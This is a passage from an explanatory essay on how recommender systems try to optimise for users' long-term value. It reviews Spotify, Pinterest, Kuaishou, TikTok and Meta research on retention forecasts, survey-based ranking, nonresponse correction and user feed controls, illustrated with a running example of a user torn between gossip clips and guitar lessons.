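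Still, a rough forecast may be good enough to choose between two versions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop often found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure.

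### Sixty days of podcasts

Spotify has applied these ideas to recommending podcasts. It used to rank unfamiliar shows by the chance that a listener would try them. The approach in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) adds a forecast of "stickiness", or how strong a listening habit the person will form with the show:

Score = probability of trying the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

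Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of trying a comedy podcast and would then listen to it on four days. She has a 6% chance of trying a guitar podcast and would then listen to it on nine days. Multiplying the chance by the number of days gives the comedy podcast a score of 0.40 and the guitar podcast 0.54, so the recommender ranks the guitar podcast first even though she is less likely to try it.

A new show has no 60-day record, and waiting for one would mean recommending the show for two months without knowing how listeners respond to it. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, treat this as a bandit problem, in which software repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value by trying them. Their method uses data from 200 older shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. It initially forecasts that a new show will resemble the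 older ones, then revises the forecast every day as more of the listeners' records come in. When the show has few listeners, the forecast changes only a little, because those listeners may be unusual.

The software randomly picks a plausible value for each show, allowing for uncertainty, and recommends the show with the highest value. This means it occasionally tests shows whose value is uncertain. With enough listeners, the first eight days account for half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and the first month for 95%. In simulations using real listening records, an alternative method that used only next-day returns settled on mediocre shows and stopped improving.

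Spotify then tested the forecasting part on its app, without the random exploration. Recommendations for the comparison group already used the 60-day score, but only once records were complete. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues report in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) that each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more days of listening within 60 days. Across all shows on that shelf the gain was 7%, but people tried slightly fewer new shows.

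This is strong evidence that a company can train on a two-month outcome without waiting two months. It is weaker evidence that listeners were better off, because the target was habitual listening. If Ruth played a daily gossip podcast on 40 days and finished a guitar course over ten days, the podcast would count four times as much.

### Recent results from Pinterest and Kuaishou

Pinterest has looked for early signs that occasional users will start returning regularly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked at what these people had done differently on the day before the change began. Clicking on many Pins seemed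 to be a good sign, but it became a bad one after they adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. Saving Pins and following a trail from one to the next remained good signs.

Pinterest's ranking model now credits a recommendation for what the user does later in the session, with less credit for each further step. In a live test, rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Another version penalised Pins that people opened and left within a second. It looked good overall, but over time it reduced retention among less frequent users, so Pinterest shortened the limit for them to half a second. A third version gave extra weight to Pins outside a person's established interests, and the share of weekly users with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. This version comes closest to helping people discover new tastes, though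 it doesn't measure whether people are glad to have them.

Wang and colleagues support their choice of rewards by noting that deeper activity is correlated with longer sessions, and longer sessions with a faster return. After a session of more than five minutes, people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than after a shorter one. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't establish cause. Boredom, for example, may lead someone both to have long sessions and to come back soon. The argument also relies on session length, which Kleinberg and colleagues found hard to interpret. By this reasoning, Ruth's nineteen videos at midnight would be a promising sign if she opened the app again at breakfast.

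Kuaishou's researchers have tried to get round the problem of credit. In *PrefRec*, a "teacher" looks at two histories of user behaviour, each covering 100 requests for recommendations, and says which is better. A model then gives every recommendation a reward, chosen so that the better history tends to have the higher total:

Probability that the teacher prefers history A = e^(total reward of A) / (e^(total reward of A) + e^(total reward of B))

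After 20,000 such comparisons, the model can estimate how much a single recommendation contributed without anyone specifying it. On past data from about 100,000 users of a short-video app, the resulting recommender beat the best alternative by 21% on a measure of session length and 55% on a measure of how often people visited.

A script acted as the teacher in these experiments, although the paper's full title refers to "human preferences". The script selected whichever history showed more improvement in session length or visiting frequency. Xue and colleagues reason that a user who becomes more active is satisfied with the recommendations. By that reasoning, Ruth would count as satisfied if she went from one visit a day to ten, even if she had spent the month trying to cut down.

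### Two speeds of return

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate return visits made on impulse from those that reflect value. They start from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which Ruth either uses the app or quits, but replace that choice with a rate of visiting that rises and falls with her experience.

Their tool is a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks. Here the events are visits to the app, and each past visit adds two amounts to Ruth's current rate of visiting:

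Visiting rate = μ + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The rate μ (mu) is how often she would visit anyway, and s is the time since the past visit. The first amount represents impulse, and the second represents value. Each α (alpha) is the number of extra visits a session directly causes through impulse or value, and each β (beta) is how fast that effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

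Suppose time is measured in weeks, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. A gossip session has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a guitar session has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.4. The table shows how much each session adds to Ruth's visiting rate, in visits per week.

| Time since the session | Added by the gossip session | Added by the guitar session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a week | 0.28 | 0.30 |
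| 1 week | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 weeks | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Extra visits caused directly** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Both sessions bring Ruth back equally often, so a company that only counted her visits couldn't tell them apart. The timing of her return distinguishes them, because the gossip session brings her back almost at once or not at all.

The separation is possible because a sum of two exponentially fading parts can be split in only one way, as long as the parts fade at different speeds. The company can therefore work out both speeds from the timing of Ruth's returns. By comparing sessions with different content, it can then learn which kinds of video enlarge the fast part and which enlarge the slow part. This gives it two profiles of her tastes, and it ranks videos using only the one based on the slow part.

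Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of values fits a given pattern of visits, and that the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. The proof requires Ruth to have seen varied enough content, and the company to know the relevant features of every video. There must also be a period when she would have seen the same videos whenever she arrived. The most demanding condition is that what the app shows her can't depend on when she visited before, which personalised feeds break whenever they adapt to a user's recent visits.

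The experiments used simulated visits by one user at a time, generated from the same model, with 1,000 items described by ten features. The method recovered the two profiles well when their speeds differed (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1), but poorly when the speeds were equal. Ranking by the slow profile gave the user the highest value possible in the simulation. Ranking by both profiles together, which represented ranking for engagement, gave little more than half as much value when the two profiles conflicted even slightly. Ranking by both did much better when most of the available items were valuable.

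The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, but this would help only if those users also had similar impulses and values. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real visits.

Even with unlimited data, the proof would establish only that the fast and slow effects can be told apart. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect represents value. If habits last for weeks, as Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment suggests, the method may count them as value and recommend whatever strengthens them. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, and accept that people may keep returning when their goals aren't being met. They cite evidence that retention and value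 are positively correlated, and expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average.

### What else brings people back

Ruth may open the app because the last guitar lesson was good, but she may also open it out of habit when she gets into bed, because a notification has arrived, or because her friends arrange their rehearsals on it. In the last case, she could dislike everything in the feed and still have perfect retention. The limits that Allcott and colleagues' participants set on their own phones suggest that regular users are often unhappy with how much they return.

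Cunningham also reports that people consistently return more to feeds ranked by engagement than to chronological ones. Yet the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit liked the engagement feed's posts only slightly more than the chronological feed's. A company that optimized for retention instead of engagement might therefore end up with much the same feed.

The opposite mistake is to treat leaving as failure. A dating app that finds someone a lasting partner loses two users. If a short course teaches Ruth enough chords to play with her friends, she may spend her evenings at rehearsals and hardly open the app again. A padded course would keep her using the app for longer. Measuring success by retention penalises a service most when it fully solves a problem that doesn't recur.

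Retention is more informative about things people need repeatedly, such as news, music or search results. It is most informative when people can easily go elsewhere, have had time to learn what the service is like, and return without prompting. The Facebook and YouTube results fit this description fairly well. Clickbait and pointless notifications disappoint people soon after they respond, and many eventually stop responding. The same thing happened when Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. People at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually came back less often.

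Even then, a return visit shows at most that Ruth expects the app to be better than her alternative, not how much better. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she comes back whether the feed is worth 10 to her or 1. A company can learn more by asking people whether an item makes them want to return, as Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do in *Retentive Relevance*. It can also switch off notifications for a random group to see who still comes.

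A record of visits also can't distinguish Ruth's momentary self from her long-term or future self. Thirty visits in a month might be bedtime impulses, planned lessons, or the habits of someone who has become a gossip fan because of a winter of clips. Waiting longer makes this worse in one respect, because after a year the feed has helped to shape the person who returns. If the company kept whichever feed had the best retention after twelve months, it could easily choose the year of clips that Ruth today rates 3 out of 10, and her daily visits would then count as proof that it had chosen well.

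## Training on what users say in surveys

A record of Ruth's visits can't show whether she is glad she made them, but the company can ask her. It can't ask about every video, so it asks a small sample of users about a small sample of videos and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It then adds the prediction to the ranking score, alongside the predicted likes and comments.

Platforms were training on survey responses well before they published much evidence about it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but that other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear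 public evidence either way.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does it. The app occasionally shows a user a survey between videos, with three possible answers: they liked the last video, they didn't, or neither. A model learns from the replies how the answer depends on the user, the video and its creator. It can then estimate the probability of each answer for someone who has never seen the survey. Leaving aside that TikTok uses several survey questions at once, the formula is:

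Ranking score = score from other predictions + w × predicted probability of the survey answer

The weight w is negative for an answer like "I don't like it" and positive for a favourable one.

Suppose Ruth's app asks people whether a video was worth their time. The model predicts a 0.3 probability that she will say yes about the gossip clip and 0.8 for the guitar lesson. The engagement scores are still 1.47 for the clip and 0.64 for the lesson.

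| Weight of the survey term | Gossip clip | Guitar lesson | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 0.64 | Gossip clip |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.44 | Gossip clip |
| 2 | 2.07 | 2.24 | Guitar lesson |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.84 | Guitar lesson |

The lesson overtakes the clip at a weight of 1.66. The company has to choose that weight itself, as it does for a like or a save.

The predictions are also rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in what people said. This is partly because the model predicts Ruth's answer largely from her behaviour and that of other users. If she behaves like people who think gossip is worth their time, the model will probably predict that she thinks so too.

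### Two questions tested at Meta

Meta has since published results for two survey questions. Bakhshi and colleagues asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this", a measure they call "Retentive Relevance". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked other samples whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

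They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model given each person's past four weeks of activity, what they had done that day and how they had reacted to the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Neither of the other two questions made a significant difference.

Among people with little history on the app, a reply of "very likely" to a survey question about one video raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. The reply may reflect the person's habits as well as the video, since someone who opens the app every night could truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any clip. The model already has data on the habits of regular users but much less on those of occasional users, which may be why the reply changed its predictions for them so much.

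To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict the answer for any user and video. If the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points, and it loses more the lower the probability is. In between, the score stays the same, because the prediction is too uncertain to act on. A 14-day live test gave these results:

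| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skips | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues give all the changes in percentage points, though the figure for sessions is presumably a percentage, since sessions are a count. The effect on return visits is barely distinguishable from zero. The fall in complaints is much larger and is better evidence that users preferred the new ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks is too short to establish any longer-run value to users.

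Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Facebook asks this in randomly chosen sessions, and people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to two categories and adjusts for the fact that some groups reply more often than others. It then trains a small additional model to predict the answer, using the main ranking model's predictions among the inputs. Much of the survey's contribution is therefore a better way to combine predictions Facebook already had.

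Facebook previously inferred people's interests with a rule of thumb. When the rule identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found 66.1% of the videos that people said matched their interests, up from 45.4%. Facebook now gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down.

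In live tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but doesn't say by how much. The ratings show that the model does what Meta trained it to do. The rise in engagement is harder to interpret, for the same reason longer sessions are.

The interest question didn't help Bakhshi and colleagues predict who would return, yet ranking by it apparently made people return more. These results are compatible because a person's habits can predict their return so well that their answer adds nothing, while a feed with more of what people say they like can still bring some of them back. A company that discards every question that doesn't improve its predictions could therefore lose some that are useful for ranking.

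### The people who don't answer

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows surveys on about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If Ruth watched sixty videos a night, she would answer at most about twice a year.

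There are so few survey answers that a model trained on them together with clicks and watch times would hardly learn from them. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of the model only on survey answers, then adjust the main ranking slightly towards that part's predictions. In a seven-day test in two sections of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

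The few users who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) is a rare attempt to measure this, although in customer-service chats rather than feeds. It used a model to estimate satisfaction from the transcripts of all the chats, whether or not the customer returned the survey. The average estimate was 3.62 for the 537 customers who returned it and 2.91 for the 8,343 who didn't, so a company that relied on returned surveys would have overestimated its customers' satisfaction.

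The usual correction is to estimate how likely each person was to answer and give more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to. Suppose an app asks 500 gossip fans and 500 other people about a clip. One in ten fans answers, and 40 of those 50 answers are favourable. Only one in fifty of the others answers, and 3 of those 10 answers are favourable. Overall, 43 of the 60 answers are favourable, or 72%. If each fan's answer counts ten times and each of the others' fifty times, the figure falls to 55%, which is what the app would have found if everyone had answered and each group's opinions had split as its respondents' did.

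Yu and colleagues found that this correction improved their predictions most clearly for people who seldom answer surveys, as it should. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

The correction assumes that people who answer are like the people in their group who don't. It can adjust for how rarely Ruth answers surveys, but it can't easily adjust for her answering only when a video didn't absorb her. Kuaishou also waits until people have watched seven seconds or half of the video before it asks, so it gets no answers from those who skip immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by asking about skipped videos too.

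### Inferring value from several behaviours

Since survey answers are so scarce, it would help to learn from ordinary behaviour without treating every tap as approval. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this with the notifications that Twitter sent people about tweets. They assume that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and they treat clicks, replies and other behaviour as evidence of this hidden value. To give value a meaning, they need one behaviour, the "anchor", whose connection with value they simply assume. They chose the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on something they value.

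A simplified calculation shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they click on but don't value. If they press it on 0.7% of all the notifications they click on, then 35% (0.7/2) of these had no value to them and 65% had some. If they press it on only 0.14% of the notifications they both click on and reply to, then 7% of these had no value and 93% had some.

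The rates of pressing the button are invented, but 65% and 93% are the figures the researchers' model gave for a click and a reply, after they fitted it to three days of data from millions of users. It gave 77% for watching a video and 95% for staying on the tweet for more than twelve seconds. The model also learned how behaviours combine. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the probability that they valued it was 91%. If they clicked on it while already in the app and then stayed as long, the probability was only 64%. A ranking score that only adds up points for each behaviour can't represent this difference.

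The results depend heavily on what the designer assumes. An earlier version of the model left out that people often open a notification before they dismiss it, so it treated most kinds of engagement as evidence that people did not value what they had seen. Nobody can observe the 2% in the example, so Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated the corresponding figures using notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that none of those had any value and that half of the ones chosen by the algorithm did. They describe this as a rough method that needs care.

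They also refused to judge the model by whether it raised engagement, because that can't test a measure of value that differs from engagement. They suggest checking, for example, whether the model predicts what survey respondents say they value.

In Ruth's case, the problem is the anchor. She hardly ever presses "See less often" on a gossip clip at midnight, so the model would estimate that she values gossip, when her not pressing it shows only that the clip didn't annoy her at the time. A company could instead use a more considered response as the anchor, such as an answer Ruth gives the next morning, and infer from her behaviour how she would probably have answered about the clips it didn't ask about.

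### Which self replies

The wording of a question has a similar effect, because it influences which version of Ruth answers. Suppose the survey term has a weight of 2 and the app could ask any of three questions. The probabilities are again made up.

| Question | Favourable answer, gossip clip | Favourable answer, guitar lesson | Score, gossip clip | Score, guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it worth your time? | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.07 | 2.24 |
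| Does it match your interests? | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.87 | 2.14 |
| Will you return for more like this? | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Ruth could answer all three honestly. Gossip does match her interests, in the sense that it interests her, whether or not she wants it to. The company would have to give the interest question a weight of nearly 17 to put the lesson first. To answer the question about returning, Ruth has to predict her own behavior, and she knows herself well enough to say that she will be back for more gossip. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also say "very likely". With these probabilities, no weight on the question about returning could put the lesson first, because a higher weight only increases the clip's lead.

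Asking whether a video was "worth your time" comes closest to capturing the judgement of a user's long-term self, since it prompts the user to compare the video with what else they could have done. Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", is furthest from that judgement. Li and colleagues chose it because it captures the immediate experience, and they contrast it with questions about lasting interests or values.

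Bakhshi and colleagues' data suggest that the difference matters in practice. For material on learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, people's answers about returning had an average correlation of 0.69 with their answers about whether it was worth their time. For celebrities, technology and fashion, that correlation was only 0.51, and answers about returning correlated more closely with interest. So the choice of question probably matters most for content like Ruth's gossip.

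Question wording and answer scales also affect survey results. Cunningham and colleagues report that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants had also found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

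None of these questions protects the future self, because a winter of clips could raise Ruth's ratings of gossip on all three.

Even a well-worded question may get a careless reply from someone who wants to see the next video. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may answer at random. If a fifth of users did so, choosing yes or no with equal probability, and everyone else answered as before, the predicted "worth your time" answers in the example would shift from 0.30 to 0.34 for the clip and from 0.80 to 0.74 for the lesson. With a weight of 2, the clip would score 2.15 and the lesson 2.12, putting the clip back in first place.

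The company could wait for a better time and ask Ruth about her last session when she next opens the app, as some platforms do. She would then be judging the whole evening, knowing how she had slept. But her answer wouldn't show which of the nineteen videos she regretted, and people who have left for good never see the question. Broader questions are even harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move measures such as general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most tests to detect. Companies ask about single videos partly because those answers do respond to changes in ranking.

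### Surveys that have to improve retention

A company can try many survey questions and keep the ones that suit it. In 2020 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and moved those posts down. According to the New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, this reduced objectionable content but also how often people opened Facebook. An internal summary gave the drop in visits as the reason for trying a different approach. Gizmodo adds that Facebook then released a milder version that affected visits less.

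In Ruth's case, the company could do the same thing by adjusting the weight. Suppose that with a weight of 2 on "worth your time", the lesson comes first and Ruth opens the app a little less often. The company then lowers the weight to 1.5, which gives the clip a score of 1.92 and the lesson 1.84. Her visits recover, and the company can truthfully say that it ranks videos by what users consider worth their time, although she sees the clip first, as she did before.

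Retentive Relevance uses a survey question that its designers wrote to predict return visits and judged mainly by how well it did so. It predicted them better than "worth your time" did. But Ruth's answers to a question about her considered judgement should sometimes differ from a forecast of her behaviour, and those differences are the reason for asking it. Li and colleagues checked their survey similarly, by confirming that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with those they didn't. That is reasonable evidence that people weren't answering at random. However, if a company required answers to match behaviour closely, its survey would only repeat information it already had from clicks.

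Workshop participants also described choosing survey questions to fit existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. The company can then cite users' answers in support of a decision it had already made.

Such surveys can still be useful. In Meta's and TikTok's tests, people complained less, which neither company would have achieved simply by making videos more gripping. At Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. But these improvements come from cases where what people say they want roughly matches what brings them back. The published results include little evidence of how companies act when the two conflict, apart from the Facebook example, where the company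 gave the survey lower priority.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that independent surveys ask users whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. This outside check would help because the platform couldn't choose the wording. The platform would also have less opportunity to tune its system to the answers, since they wouldn't feed into the ranking.

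### Asking fewer people for longer

The Knight-Georgetown Institute also suggests deliberative processes, in which a small group of users works intensively on how a recommender could serve people's long-term interests, and the platform applies the group's conclusions to everyone. The group might meet for several weekends, see what different rankings would show, hear from engineers and people who have struggled with overuse, then make recommendations.

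A panel of users would avoid several problems with a one-tap survey. Its members would have time to think and would know what their answers were for, and the organisers could select them to resemble the users as a whole. They could also consider questions that a survey about a single video can't settle, such as what to ask users, when to ask it, and how much engagement the platform should give up for a favourable answer.

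But a panel consults people only at their most reflective, so it has the bias Schelling noticed in his own writing about getting out of bed. A group that has spent a weekend discussing wasted time may undervalue half an hour of gossip. People who would give up a weekend to take part may also differ from those who wouldn't, even if the organisers balance the group by age and background.

A user panel's conclusions could also be hard to turn into a ranking. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes panels of journalists and technologists who tried to define goals for selecting news. One panel recommended separating opinion from news with clear labels, but noted that publishers don't use such labels consistently. A panel of ordinary users would need at least as much help as these experts.

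If a panel decided that music lessons are better than gossip, and the platform ranked lessons higher for everyone, the panel would face the same objection as a company with its own list of worthy activities. The panel could more easily defend choosing a procedure that lets users judge for themselves whether gossip is worth their time. For example, it could decide that the app should ask "Was this worth your time?" the next morning and give the answer a weight of at least 2, even if visits fell.

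## User controls, time limits and other ways to bind a later choice

A user panel would choose one procedure for everybody, but Ruth could also set her own terms on a Saturday morning, when she is rested, that apply at midnight. She could train the feed by turning down gossip, tell it in words what to show her, or limit how long she can watch. Each method lets her considered judgement partly control a later impulse. They differ mainly in how much self-control she still needs when the impulse arrives.

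### Training the feed by turning videos down

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what it takes for a user to train a feed that maximises viewing time. In the model, everyone watches gossip for longer than guitar lessons, but some users, including Ruth, get more value from the lessons. Ruth's system 2 determines whether she accepts each video, and her system 1 determines how long she watches it.

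Users move first. Ruth commits to a rule for how often she will accept gossip, and the app, which has records of many users, responds with whatever brings in the most minutes. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Moving first helps Ruth because she can make gossip unprofitable. Suppose she watches for 10 minutes whenever she accepts gossip and for 4 minutes whenever she accepts a lesson, and she accepts every lesson. If she accepts gossip with a probability of f, each offer of gossip brings in 10f minutes on average. Lessons are more profitable only if:

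10f < 4, so f < 0.4

She therefore has to accept gossip less than 40% of the time. If she turns down half of it, she gives up a lot of fun for nothing, because gossip still brings in 5 minutes per offer.

The app also has to learn that Ruth isn't a gossip fan, and how it does so depends on its other users. Suppose it considers only the next video, fans accept everything, and people like Ruth refuse all gossip. Opening with gossip gets 10 minutes from each fan and nothing from the others, while opening with a lesson gets 4 minutes from everyone. The app will open with a lesson only if more than 60% of its users refuse gossip. Otherwise it will offer every newcomer gossip first, and Ruth will have to turn some down to show what she wants.

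Turning gossip down costs her something, because she does enjoy it. Suppose a lesson is worth 5 to her and gossip 4. If she refuses the first gossip clip, she gets nothing from it, but the app switches to lessons, since fans never refuse. Over n videos she gets 5(n − 1), compared with 4n if she accepts gossip throughout. Refusing pays only if she looks more than five videos ahead. Shirali calls this the critical horizon, and the general formula is:

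Critical horizon = value of a lesson / (value of a lesson − value of gossip)

If gossip were worth 4.5 to her, she would have to look ten videos ahead to see a reason to refuse it. Users who don't look that far ahead accept the gossip every time, and the app trains them instead of being trained by them.

A button for stating preferences can shorten the critical horizon. Suppose Ruth can click it to show that she doesn't want gossip, and the effort of clicking lowers her payoff by 0.1. She then no longer has to refuse every gossip clip to show this. She can accept just under 40% of them, which is few enough to keep gossip unprofitable. The first offer is then worth about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to her instead of nothing, and the critical horizon falls from 5 videos to 3.5.

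The model assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the app can work out their strategies. It also treats a person's aims as fixed during a session. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working and finds a favourite singer too distracting. The same person may want that singer in the evening, when a feed that learned too much from the working day would recommend the wrong music.

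The assumption least likely to hold for Ruth is that system 2 decides whether to accept each video. That may be true of the first few clips, but by midnight, with clips playing automatically, she may not be making any decisions the app could learn from.

### What the buttons do

Most large apps already have a button like the one in the model. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not interested" button with simulated accounts. They developed a way to copy one account's viewing history to another, so they could treat identical accounts differently. In one test, accounts that had watched a lot of cooking videos each went through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested", which was about what an account with no history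 would get.

The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten of them and about equally well in the other five. After 200 videos of showing disinterest, some accounts began watching the topic again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped, and in five for those that had used the button.

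When a rejected topic returns, it isn't always a fault, since people can regain an interest in cooking, for example. But a simulated account that resumes watching looks just like a person who has given in. If Ruth marks gossip "Not interested" on Saturday and watches three gossip clips on Tuesday night, TikTok may base its recommendations on what she watched rather than on her earlier request. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

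Evidence from YouTube is older and seems contradictory. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick ran an experiment in 2022 in which simulated users watched 40 videos on a political topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page, but nothing they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. In Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, an experiment with 22,722 volunteers, the same button prevented only 11% of bad recommendations, and the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%.

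The simulated users did nothing but press the button repeatedly on a single topic. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally, so they may have rejected a video one day and watched something similar the next. Mozilla also counted any similar video as a failure. One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and three months later was still getting videos about people who had swallowed strange things. Together, the experiments suggest that the button can work for someone who uses it as persistently as the simulated users did, but does much less for everyone else.

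Many people never try to use the controls for their recommendations. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" option existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

### Instructions and reminders

A button applies to one video at a time, but Ruth's wish to learn the guitar applies to all of them. Platforms have begun to accept broader requests. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that lets people choose topics that interest them. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026) reports that users of Threads, Meta's app for short posts, can ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days. A seven-day request can stay in effect through a bad night, but Ruth has to remember to renew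 it.

People seem to like giving instructions in their own words. In a study for *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd looked for films with and without a box for plain-language requests. They rated the box 6.1 for value and reported no significant increase in effort. People who don't know what to ask for may need help. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an automated interviewer that asks about the purpose of a feed, then its topics, then whether posts should be emotional or factual, and turns the answers into a specification.

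But a good instruction can still fail if the user forgets it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to solve this with a browser extension for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users list topics they want to see more of or avoid. While they scroll, the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits one of their topics, suggests new topics after a like or dislike, and summarises what they have been watching.

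Compass also trains the feed for the user. If a wanted topic makes up less than 6% of a user's videos over 48 hours, the extension searches for videos on that topic in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that fails, it inserts such videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos on unwanted topics before they appear. This avoids the main difficulty in Shirali's model, because the software sends the signals even when Ruth is too tired to.

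The researchers tested Compass on 15 people over ten days, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version. The other seven had the same topic list and filter but no reminders, and had to press a button to retrain the feed after the initial setup.

| Measure | Full version | Version without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing topics, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos on wanted topics | 49.3% | 20.3% |
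| Share of watch time on wanted topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One person in the second group forgot that the system existed. The full version did not significantly change how much people saw of the topics they wanted to avoid, which is unsurprising because both groups had the filter. Its users rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but these differences could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

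The experiment is good evidence that reminders within a feed get people to refine their instructions, and that automatic training changes what they see. It is less clear whether this served participants' long-term selves, because they mostly named topics, such as "Beatles History", and seldom mentioned pace or compulsive use. Ruth could use Compass to fill her feed with guitar videos and still be watching them at one in the morning. The participants were also recruited from a university and used the extension on a computer, whereas Ruth watches on a phone in bed.

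### Agents that choose on the user's behalf

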